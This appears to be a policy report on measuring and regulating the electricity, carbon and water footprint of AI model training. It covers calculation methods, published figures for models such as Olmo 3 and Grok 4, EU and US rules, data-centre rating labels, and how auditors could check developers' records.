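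Power draw also varies between training phases. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that generated answers drew about 600 watts each. The chips that updated the model drew 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for those answers. Applying the pretraining average to these chips would overstate their electricity use.

Training compute is a poor substitute for measuring energy, carbon or water. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh. That is 2.7 times as much energy as the illustrative run for five times the compute, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that each of Grok 4's chips did more work per hour and drew less power. Yet the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that developers may base their energy figure on compute if they don't know the real one.

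### From electricity to carbon

Emissions depend on the power stations that supply the run:

Carbon = energy × emissions per kWh

With a grid factor of 0.35 kilograms per kWh, the illustrative run emits about 41,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that also covers other greenhouse gases. The factors below come from Epoch AI, Morrison and colleagues, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026), and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of small Portuguese-language models.

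| Power supply | Kilograms per kWh | Illustrative run, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| French grid in 2024 (Lucie 7B) | 0.0217 | 2,500 |
| Texas site (Olmo 3) | 0.332 | 39,000 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia (Tucano 2) | 0.38 | 44,000 |
| Natural gas (Grok 4) | 0.49 | 57,000 |

Moving the run from gas power to the French grid would therefore cut its emissions by more than 95% without saving any electricity.

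These are location-based figures, which use the emissions of the local supply. Companies also report market-based figures, which account for the clean power they buy through contracts or certificates. If the developer bought enough clean power for 90% of the illustrative run, and the rest had the grid's average emissions, its market-based figure would be 4,100 tonnes. If it bought enough for the whole run, the figure would be zero, although the local power stations might have burned just as much fuel. Meta's documentation for its Llama 3.1 models reports location-based emissions of 11,390 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero.

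How much a clean power purchase reduces emissions depends on what it pays for. A long contract that gets a new wind farm built can reduce them, while a certificate from an old hydroelectric dam may change nothing. Timing also matters, because the run draws 84 megawatts day and night, and annual accounting lets a company offset gas power used at midnight with surplus solar power from noon. If hour-by-hour matching showed that its clean supply covered only 60% of the run's electricity, about 16,000 tonnes of emissions would remain.

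Under a rule that requires "the carbon footprint", a developer could thus report 41,000, 16,000 or zero tonnes for the same meter reading. Requiring the location-based figure, with purchases listed separately, would make sites comparable and still give developers credit for buying clean power. Certificates for purchased electricity also shouldn't cancel emissions from a developer's own on-site gas turbines.

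### Water on site and at power plants

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. Power plants also use water, mostly for cooling, so the full calculation has two parts:

Water = energy × (litres per kWh on site + litres per kWh at power plants)

Epoch AI uses an average of 1.8 litres per kWh on site, while Olmo 3's data centre used none because it recirculated its cooling water in a closed loop. Its power supply consumed 1.29 litres per kWh. At the French supercomputer Jean Zay, where Lucie 7B was trained, the figures were 0.07 on site and 0.86 for French electricity. Applying these rates to the illustrative run gives:

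| Cooling and power supply | On site, million litres | At power plants, million litres | Total, million litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on-site use, with Olmo 3's power supply | 210 | 151 | 361 |
| Closed loop, with Olmo 3's power supply | 0 | 151 | 151 |
| Jean Zay's cooling, with French electricity | 8 | 100 | 108 |

A company that reported only on-site water could truthfully give zero for a run that used 151 million litres elsewhere. The total can also mislead, because water use matters most where water is scarce, and the power plants may draw on a different river from the data centre. A regulator therefore needs the on-site and off-site figures, and the location of each.

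Reports also have to distinguish withdrawal, the water a site takes in, from consumption, the part it doesn't return. Jean Zay withdraws 3,000 cubic metres a year, half of which evaporates while the rest goes to the wastewater network.

### What belongs in the footprint?

So far the calculation covers only one successful run. The largest omission is usually the earlier work. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs took 82% of chip-hours, excluding synthetic data generation, so Morrison and colleagues calculate that reporting only the final runs would understate the impact about fivefold. If the same ratio applied to the illustrative run, the total would exceed 600 GWh.

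Final training runs also make up a minority of compute spending in company accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The shares of electricity may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs.

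The EU's compute total excludes experiments run only to gain knowledge, so an energy estimate based on it would miss much of the energy used for research. Assigning experiments to a particular model is difficult, though, because one experiment may help develop several. If each model's report included the experiment's full energy use, adding the reports together would count that energy several times. A developer could instead report each final run separately and give one annual total for research.

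Post-training Olmo 3's larger reasoning model used 98 megawatt-hours (MWh). That was 17 times as much as post-training the version without long reasoning, but only 6.5% as much as training the base model they shared. Generating answers for reinforcement learning took 87% of the 98 MWh. This step is technically inference, so a rule that defined training as updating the parameters would exclude most of that energy.

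Hardware manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions when the electricity is low-carbon. Léobet and colleagues attributed 46% of the emissions from Jean Zay's H100 chips and their supporting equipment to manufacturing, with small amounts for refrigerant leaks and diesel. For Olmo 3, manufacturing made up only 4%. The estimated manufacturing emissions per chip-hour are similar, at 17 grams for Jean Zay and 13 for Olmo 3. Most of the difference in share arises because Olmo 3 used Texas electricity, which is 15 times as carbon-intensive as the French electricity that Jean Zay uses.

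Both estimates are rough. Morrison and colleagues had no manufacturing data from chipmakers and took a four-year lifespan from earlier studies, while Léobet and colleagues assumed that computing equipment would last ten years. If that equipment lasted only four years, the share for Jean Zay would rise from 46% to 58%.

Shared facilities need a rule for dividing their total footprint among users. Lucie 7B used 574,564 of the 11.4 million H100 hours that Jean Zay's users consumed in a year, or about 5%, so it was assigned the same share of the emissions, which came to 21 tonnes. Dividing by all available hours, including idle ones, would have reduced its share to 19 tonnes and left the emissions for idle hours unassigned.

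The estimate of Lucie's water use depends heavily on the method. Léobet and colleagues attributed 76 cubic metres to Lucie, which is 5% of the whole site's water use. But other parts of the supercomputer used more than half the electricity. Multiplying Lucie's own electricity use by the site's average water use per unit of electricity gives about 36 cubic metres.

Other companies may also modify a model after its release. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position* that modified versions of Llama 3 could together use 0.5 to 3 times the original training compute. However, the 146 known versions in their example took at most 500 chip-hours each, for a total of no more than 73,000, or about 1% of the original 7.7 million. Reaching half the original compute would take 7,700 versions at 500 chip-hours each. A popular open model could have that many, but its original developer could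 neither measure nor control their energy use.

### Published figures for particular models

The table lists the most recently published figures first. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, and for Llama 3.1 and older models, come mainly from Raza and colleagues' compilation. The electricity figures for the two oldest models come from Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported the results for Mistral Large 2.

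| Model | Electricity | Carbon, tonnes | Water, million litres | Method and scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie 7B | About 0.5 GWh | 21 | 0.08, on site only | Site's electricity readings, divided by chip-hours; includes manufacture |
| Olmo 3 | 12.3 GWh | 4,251 | 15.9 | Measured chip power plus overheads; includes experiments, synthetic data and manufacture |
| Grok 4 | 310 GWh | 154,000 | 754 | Outside estimate for the final run |
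| Mistral Large 2 | Not given | 20,400 | 281 | Life cycle analysis; includes 18 months of use |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not given | About 545 | 1.9–4.3 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Not given | 8,930 | 40–88 | Meta's carbon figure, assuming full chip power; outside estimate for water |
| GPT-4 | Not given | 4,240–18,870 | 76–170 | Outside estimates |
| BLOOM | 0.43 GWh | 25–50 | 0.8–1.7 | Developers' carbon figures; the higher one includes manufacture and idle power |
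| GPT-3 | 1.29 GWh | 552 | 2.5–5.6 | Outside estimates |

The rows aren't directly comparable because they cover different things. Olmo 3's final runs alone emitted 647 tonnes, less than a sixth of the total in the table. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the analysis, but the headline figure combines training and use.

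The older models show how much emissions depend on the power supply. GPT-3 used about three times as much electricity as BLOOM, but its emissions were 22 times BLOOM's lower figure. BLOOM's developers trained it in France, while the estimate for GPT-3 assumes average American electricity.

The best measurements come from relatively small open models. The table's only figure for a recent frontier model, Grok 4, is an outside estimate. Epoch AI inferred 246 million chip-hours from xAI's public statements, which it says are often vague, and then used typical values for power, cooling and water. The estimate is good enough to show that the run used hundreds of gigawatt-hours, but too imprecise for a regulator to tell whether xAI had exceeded a limit by 10%.

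### Training's share of AI's electricity

Nobody publishes a measured global split between training and inference. The International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference", as quoted in *The IEA Weighs in*. Brookings cites estimates that inference uses as much as 80 to 90% of AI computing power, but McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will overtake training only by 2030.

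Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) also judges that inference probably accounts for most of AI's energy use. It notes that training Grok 4 took only about 0.2% of the 155 terawatt-hours that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. That figure covers one large run and leaves out every other model and all the experiments.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people count as training. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, as in 2024, then training was about 5% of OpenAI's total compute counting only final runs, or about half counting all R&D.

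OpenAI is also not typical of the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that it used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a company that mainly runs other developers' models would use a much smaller share of its compute for training. Inference therefore probably uses more electricity than training worldwide, but any precise percentage is a guess. A limit on training would apply to much more of AI's electricity use if it covered research as well as final runs.

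### How many developers disclose anything?

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, examined all 754 models from 2010 to early 2025 in Epoch AI's list of notable models. They sorted them into three categories:

- **Direct disclosure:** the developer reported energy use or emissions, whether measured or estimated.
- **Indirect disclosure:** the developer published its training compute or the model's parameters, so that outsiders could estimate some of the impact.
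- **No disclosure:** the developer published neither.

From 2010 to 2018, 17% of models had indirect disclosure and none had direct. Disclosure then became more common, and direct disclosure peaked at 10% of the models released in 2022. It fell sharply as companies began to keep more details of their models secret for commercial reasons, and by the first quarter of 2025 most notable models again had no disclosure.

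The researchers also looked at model use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. In May 2025, only one of its 20 most-used models had direct disclosure and three had indirect disclosure. By amount of text processed, 84% of use went to models with no disclosure, 14% to those with indirect disclosure and 2% to those with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users in general, and these percentages exclude people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app.

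The categories are also easy to qualify for. A developer counts as disclosing directly if it gives a rough estimate for a single run, and indirectly if it publishes a model's parameters, which reveal little about how many chip-hours the training took. The study measures whether companies publish any such information, so the share that publish enough to check a footprint must be even lower.

When companies publish little data, old estimates keep circulating. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that an unusually large automated search for a model design could emit 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Journalists often presented this figure as the emissions from training any AI model, although the smallest training job in the same study emitted about 12 kilograms. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and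 found that 9% repeated the five-car comparison and only 5% explicitly called for transparency or caution.

### The Commission's search for a common method

The European Commission has ordered a study on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. For the study, it held a consultation from April to 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reported that the consultation used an anonymous online questionnaire aimed at developers of general-purpose models, companies that deploy AI and their suppliers.

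In a consultation, the European Commission asked whether companies can get the data needed to assess training and inference, and which measures of AI performance are suitable for judging efficiency. It wants to use the answers for a measurement framework under the AI Act and possibly for an energy and emissions label. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, a full assessment would require data on compute, electricity and hardware.

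A label would need a suitable measure as well as a reliable meter reading. If it showed total electricity, a small model would always rate better than a large one, even if the large one did far more useful work. If it showed electricity per unit of performance, a very large run could earn a good grade while using more electricity than a town. Showing both would avoid these problems, but the Commission would still have to choose the tests that define performance, and developers could train their models to do well on them.

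The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the responses but had apparently not done so by early December 2026. In a July 2026 version of its page, the Bundesnetzagentur wrote that the technical standards the Commission had requested on energy and resource efficiency had not arrived, so the detailed requirements for documenting AI's energy use remained undefined.

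## What environmental duties exist, and could the law limit a run?

No environmental law in the European Union or the United States limits how much electricity a training run may use. Existing duties cover records about the model, the data centre's efficiency, and pollution from on-site generators.

### The AI Act's energy record

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must keep in their technical documentation, including the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer must give the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Neither the public nor companies that build on the model have a right to see the energy figure.

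Developers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The developer of an open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore not have to keep an energy record, although training would use almost 6 GWh at the illustrative run's efficiency.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that would have required developers to apply standards for reducing energy use. The final law kept the duty to record energy use but dropped the duty to reduce it, and the record doesn't have to include carbon or water. By August 2028 the Commission must report on progress towards standards for energy-efficient development and assess whether binding measures are necessary. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reported that the Commission lacked a legal basis under the Act for the energy label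 it was considering.

### A dispute over missing figures

The Code of Practice includes a documentation form with entries for training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and a description of the method. A signatory can enter "N/A" if it can't estimate the energy because a compute or hardware provider has not supplied critical information, but it should state what information it lacks.

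Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature, called this exemption a major loophole that violated the Act, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025). He asked the Commission to fix it when it assessed whether the Code was adequate. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. In October 2025 Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. He argued that the exemption made the transparency duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (2025).

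The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* records. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission for an answer on the energy requirements, an explanation of why it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and a meeting by 20 March. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act. Lagodinsky had suggested such an act because it would give the Code general validity across the EU.

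Lagodinsky's reading fits the text of the Act better than the Code does. When the energy figure is unknown, Annex XI already provides for estimating it from compute, which a developer has to estimate anyway to know whether its model crosses the thresholds. Suppose the developer of the illustrative run rented its chips and the data centre's owner refused to reveal its PUE. Chip-hours and typical server power would still give 97 GWh for the computing equipment, and a PUE from 1.1 to 1.5 would put the total between 107 and 146 GWh. That range is too wide for enforcing a limit, but it is much more useful than no figure.

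A voluntary code cannot remove a duty in the Act, so the AI Office could still ask for a better answer. But a company that had filled in the form as instructed would have a good argument against a fine.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An Ombudsman's conclusions do not bind the Commission and cannot change the Code, so Lagodinsky's complaint put pressure on the Commission but did not remove the "N/A" option.

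### Site reports that the public can't see

EU rules on data centres apply to the site, regardless of what it computes. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, operators must report energy and water figures to a European database if their computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The illustrative run's equipment would draw 70 megawatts, 140 times that threshold.

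The reports cover a whole year and don't separate training from other work, so a 58-day run would be combined with whatever the chips did in the other ten months. A model trained in Texas and sold in Europe would not appear in the database, although the AI Act would still require its developer to record the energy used.

About 770 data centres have to report, but only half did so in 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026). The public can see little of the reported data. According to the European Commission's (2026) draft rating rules, the Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make data centres publish certain information, but the EU's database shows it only in aggregated form. The 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential.

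A complaint under the Aarhus Convention challenges this secrecy. The convention, a 1998 treaty that binds the EU, gives the public a right to environmental information held by public authorities, which it defines to include information on energy. Authorities can withhold information to protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly, and it does not cover information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

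Operators do have a reason to keep power figures secret. Anyone who knew that the illustrative run's site drew 84 megawatts, and assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.2, could calculate that it held 50,000 chips. It is also debatable whether electricity use counts as information on emissions when the emissions come from a distant power station. In a 2016 case brought by Greenpeace and a pesticide campaign group, the EU's Court of Justice held that the emissions rule does not cover every piece of information with some link to emissions. But it is harder to justify treating every figure from every site as secret without weighing the public interest in each case. The claim to secrecy is also much weaker for a site that burns gas in its own turbines than for one that buys all its power from the grid.

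### The A to G label

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which sets up a label like the ones on refrigerators. In June, Stan (2026) had reported in *EU tells Big Tech* that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed the regulation. After publication, Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise it, as DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* noted.

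Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft, which gives each site one letter for its PUE and another for its water usage effectiveness (WUE). WUE is the water a site takes in divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The database generates the label from the operator's annual report, and the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. They will be public, so outsiders can compare sites. Facilities for defence and civil protection are exempt.

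The July draft kept the limits that had appeared in March in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026):

| Class | PUE |
|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 |
| B | Above 1.15, up to 1.25 |
| C | Above 1.25, up to 1.35 |
| D | Above 1.35, up to 1.5 |
| E | Above 1.5, up to 1.7 |
| F | Above 1.7, up to 1.9 |
| G | Above 1.9 |

On this scale, a site with the illustrative run's PUE of 1.2 would be in class B. It would stay there however much electricity it used, because PUE is a ratio. Assuming each chip draws the same power throughout:

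| | Illustrative run | Twice the compute | Same compute at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Electricity | 117 GWh | About 230 GWh | About 230 GWh |
| Emissions | 41,000 tonnes | 82,000 tonnes | 82,000 tonnes |
| PUE class | B | B | B |

The label works worst in the last column, where the developer wastes half its electricity and keeps the same grade. A developer can even lose a grade by saving electricity. If better software cut the computing equipment's use from 97 to 73 GWh while cooling and other overheads stayed at 20 GWh, the total would fall to 93 GWh, but the PUE would rise to 1.27, which is class C. In practice the overheads would fall too, because the equipment would give off less heat, so the PUE would rise less or might not rise at all.

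The water letter also leaves out water used at power stations. In the July draft, class A requires at most 0.1 litres per kWh and class G begins above 1 litre. A site using Epoch AI's average of 1.8 litres would be in class G, while one with a closed cooling loop would be in class A.

Neither of the large letters depends on the source of the power. The July draft shows the source separately, along with waste heat and grid flexibility, so a reader who looks only at the letters will miss this information. Mereu, citing the news site EUobserver, points out that operators can offset fossil power with annual green certificates. The draft partly addresses this criticism. According to Linklaters, its basic indicator accepts certificates regardless of when the power was generated, but a second, stricter one requires time-matching and new generating capacity.

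Technology companies dislike the label for a different reason, which the industry association CCIA gave in the title of its response, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). The geographic objection has some merit, because a data centre in Seville needs more cooling than an identical one in northern Sweden. But if the label is meant to save energy and water, it should show that a warm, dry site is a worse place for a large training run.

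### Planned minimum standards

Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*, stresses that the label neither caps electricity use nor sets a compulsory level of efficiency. The Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on standards that would do the second of these. According to Mereu, the ideas under discussion are:

- **PUE:** below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030; below 1.3 by design for new ones, and below 1.4 within three years of opening
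- **Water:** no more than 0.4 litres per kWh by 2030
- **Power:** 100% renewable by 2030

None of this is law. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the date for a proposal, which Parliament and the member states would have to negotiate. The supporting study began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so it may finish after the proposal appears.

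The illustrative run's site would already pass the PUE test easily, but the standard would still have some effect on less efficient sites. Moving the same run from a PUE of 1.5 to 1.2 would save 29 GWh, about a fifth of the total. Some countries already require this. Mereu notes that new data centres in the Netherlands must have a PUE of 1.2 or less.

Under the water standard, the illustrative run could take in about 39 million litres on site, and a run twice as large could take in 78 million. Efficiency standards also cannot offset rapid growth. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. If the average PUE fell from 1.4 to 1.2 over that time while the computing equipment's electricity use tripled, total electricity use would still rise about 2.6-fold.

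### American bills on training energy

Congress has considered reporting of AI's environmental impacts but has not required it. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 would have ordered a federal study, started work on measurement and created a voluntary reporting system. It expired at the end of that Congress without a vote in either chamber.

California's AB 222, introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, covered energy use by AI and data centres. It passed the Assembly but did not reach the governor that year. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a separate bill on data centres' water use, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules on the industry before understanding their full effect. He signed a milder bill that allows the state to study whether data centres push costs onto other electricity customers.

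A broader California law, SB 253, may provide some information about emissions from training. Passed in 2023, it requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions, starting in 2026. The first reports must include emissions from purchased electricity. A developer that rents its chips may be able to leave out much of the emissions from its training until 2027, when companies must start reporting their suppliers' emissions. The law requires totals for the whole company, so the reports will not show how much any one training run emitted.

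### Gas turbines in Memphis

Air-pollution law has had a more direct effect on a training facility. In 2024 xAI opened Colossus, a large training site in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid could supply all the electricity the site needed, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines near neighbourhoods that already had some of the area's worst air.

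The turbines had no air permits. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment, exempt if they stayed less than a year. Environmental lawyers replied that the federal Clean Air Act has no such exemption for turbines of that size. They also said the turbines could together emit more than a thousand tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. City tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but critics objected that the tests were brief and left out ozone.

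On 2 July 2025 the county issued a permit, valid until January 2027, for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. It limits their nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year. A week later xAI released Grok 4, which it had trained at the site.

A similar dispute followed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second site, Colossus 2. State regulators there also allowed temporary turbines to run without a permit. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on gas turbines and made clear that even portable ones could need permits. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines in March. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, began legal action in 2026 over 27 turbines that it said were already operating illegally.

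Permit law has some advantages over AI law. It sets limits in tons, so a bigger site can't meet them through efficiency alone, and inspectors have decades of experience measuring exhaust. It also applies without any agreement on what counts as training. But it protects the air near the site and doesn't limit a run powered by a distant coal plant. It was also slow in Memphis, where xAI used turbines for about a year before it had a permit, long enough for six consecutive runs of 58 days.

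### Public disclosure for each model

The mildest stronger tool would be to make developers publish the electricity used to train each model. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would be convenient because the Commission already uses it to identify general-purpose models. At the illustrative run's efficiency, the thresholds correspond to very different amounts of electricity:

| Training compute | Electricity | Cost of chip time at $2 per chip-hour |
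|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.12 GWh | $139,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 11.7 GWh | $13.9 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 117 GWh | $139 million |

A run at the lowest threshold uses about as much electricity as 11 American homes do in a year. The illustrative run uses a thousand times as much, so a threshold of 10^25 would capture most of the electricity with far fewer reports. The argument for the lower threshold is that reporting takes little work once a developer has counted its chip-hours, and small runs would give researchers many more data points for checking the estimates for large ones.

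Disclosure would not save electricity by itself, but customers might use the disclosed figures to choose between models, and a government would need them before it could set a sensible limit.

### Caps and emissions trading

Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Germany, argued in *Sustainable AI Regulation* (2024) that transparency was not enough. His proposals included designing AI systems for sustainability from the start, restricting training data, capping consumption and bringing AI into the EU's emissions trading system.

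An energy cap could apply to a run, a site or a company. If a law limited each run to 100 GWh, the illustrative run would exceed the limit by 17%, and its developer would have to find a more efficient site, buy better chips or stop at about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But with the efficiency that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, 100 GWh would be enough for 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same cap would allow more computation as hardware improves.

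A cap on each run is also easy to get around. A developer could stop at 99 GWh, save the parameters and call the next stage a new run, unless the law added the stages together as the EU does for compute. If the cap covered only final runs, the developer could move work into experiments. Olmo 3's experiments used far more chip-hours than its final runs. A yearly cap for each site or company would avoid both problems.

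Emissions trading would cap total emissions across the economy or an industry and let companies trade shares of that total. The EU's system already covers power stations, which must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The number of allowances falls each year. A developer training a model in Germany therefore pays for carbon indirectly through its electricity bill. At an assumed €80 per tonne, the illustrative run's 41,000 tonnes would cost about €3.3 million. That is roughly 3% of the cost of its chip time, too little to make many developers cancel a run.

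Requiring the data centre to hand in allowances too would charge twice for the same emissions. Covering sites that burn their own fuel would make more sense, and the EU system already covers combustion plants above 20 megawatts of heat input. Outside the EU, a run might face no carbon price. The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement, but not for the carbon emitted in training a model abroad.

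A separate permit market for electricity used in AI training would have a larger effect. If a government issued permits for 1,000 GWh a year, developers could carry out only eight runs of the illustrative size. Companies that trained efficiently could sell their spare permits. But the richest developers could buy up permits to keep competitors out, and officials would have to decide how much training a country should have. Measuring a site's total electricity use would be easier than measuring training alone, because training and inference often use the same chips.

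### Clean power and flexible demand

Governments can also set conditions on how a site gets its power. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to offer public land for data centres able to train frontier models, if their developers paid for enough new clean power to match the sites' needs hour by hour. President Trump revoked the order six months later, before anyone could build anything under it.

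Ireland's energy regulator adopted a related condition in December 2025. After a transition period of several years, new data centres must cover at least 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable power generated in the country. If the illustrative run's site drew 84 megawatts all year, it would need 589 GWh of renewable power a year. Supplying that would take about 220 megawatts of new wind capacity, if the turbines averaged 30% of their maximum output. The rule also requires generators or batteries able to match the site's demand, and many operators will probably choose gas.

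Such conditions suit sites better than individual training runs, because a wind farm takes years to plan and operates for decades, while the illustrative run lasts 58 days. The conditions also create an incentive to use gas turbines on trailers, as xAI did, because these can arrive within months.

Another option is to make training pause when electricity is scarce. A Texas law passed in 2025, SB 6, requires large new users, generally those of at least 75 megawatts, to be able to cut their consumption during grid emergencies. The illustrative run would be large enough. Its developer could save a checkpoint and resume later. Each hour of pause would cost about $100,000 in idle chip time, so six hours would cost less than half a percent of the run's total. Training is easier to delay than answering chatbot users, which makes it one of the better candidates for flexible demand. Rare pauses would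 reduce emissions only slightly, but a site that routinely trained less in the evening, when gas plants often replace solar power, could reduce them more.

### Halts to data centre building

Some governments have paused approvals of data centres. Singapore did so in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with efficiency requirements, and Ireland's grid operator in effect refused new connections around Dublin for several years. In September 2026, DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, had voted to pause new applications. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups had called for a national halt, as did Senator Bernie Sanders.

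A halt on new data centres is easy to enforce, because a developer can't hide a building from a planning office. It gives the grid time to catch up with demand, which may be reason enough for local residents. But it is a crude limit on training, because it stops a hospital's data centre as well as a frontier developer's unless the law makes an exception. It also leaves existing and already approved sites alone, so a developer could still carry out the illustrative run by moving chips from serving customers to training. If only one county imposes a halt, the next large site may open in another.

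### Training's share and the rebound effect

Critics argue that environmental rules for training target the wrong part of AI, since inference probably uses more electricity than training. The illustrative run's 117 GWh is about 0.2% of the 68 TWh that Mereu gives for all EU data centres in 2024.

This is a good reason to regulate a site's total electricity use, including both training and inference. It is a weaker reason to ignore training, because a small share of the global total can still be a heavy load in one place. People living near the turbines in Memphis breathe the same exhaust whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

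The rebound effect is a more serious difficulty. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argued in 2025 that the same could happen with AI, and that technical efficiency alone does not guarantee lower total use. If chips became twice as efficient, the illustrative run would need only 58 GWh. If the developer then trained with three times the compute, the run would use 175 GWh, 50% more than before the chips improved.

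Recent history fits this pattern. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the power needed for the largest training runs was doubling every year, even though leading chips were becoming about 40% more efficient annually. Efficiency may not have caused this growth, since developers had strong reasons to scale up anyway. But many sites are limited by their power supply. A developer with an 84-megawatt connection will usually use all of it, so more efficient chips then provide more compute without saving electricity.

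Efficiency is still useful because it allows more computation per unit of electricity. The rebound effect is mainly a problem for rules that rely on ratios such as PUE. Under a fixed limit of 117 GWh, chips twice as efficient could not push electricity use above the limit. But they would let the developer train with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a limit that protected the climate would do little to restrain the model's capabilities.

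## How could an auditor check a developer's records?

Any limit on compute or electricity depends on figures that someone can check, and so far developers mostly report their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the 2023 American order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical way to verify it. An auditor can still catch many false figures by comparing records that different people and machines made for different purposes. For example, a developer that hid a large run would also have to explain the chip time and electricity the run used.

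### Six kinds of record

| Record | What it should contain | Rules it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of runs | Dates, purpose, starting parameters and approvals for every run, including failed ones | Safety: notice, approval and compute thresholds | The developer can leave a run out |
| Chip-hour logs | The number of chips each job used, and for how long | Safety: compute thresholds. Environmental: energy estimates | They don't show utilisation |
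| Data inventory | The source, download date, licence and filters for each dataset | Ethical: copyright, refusals, personal data and illegal content | The run may have used other data too |
| Electricity readings | Energy used by the computing equipment and the whole site, hour by hour | Environmental: energy and carbon. Safety: a rough check on compute | One meter may cover many jobs |
| Test results | Dates, settings, scores and the model's full answers | Safety: tests during training and decisions to halt. Ethical: bias and memorisation | The developer usually chooses the tests |
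| Staff interviews | What people did, and who decided | All three, especially halting decisions and the treatment of data workers | People can lie or forget |

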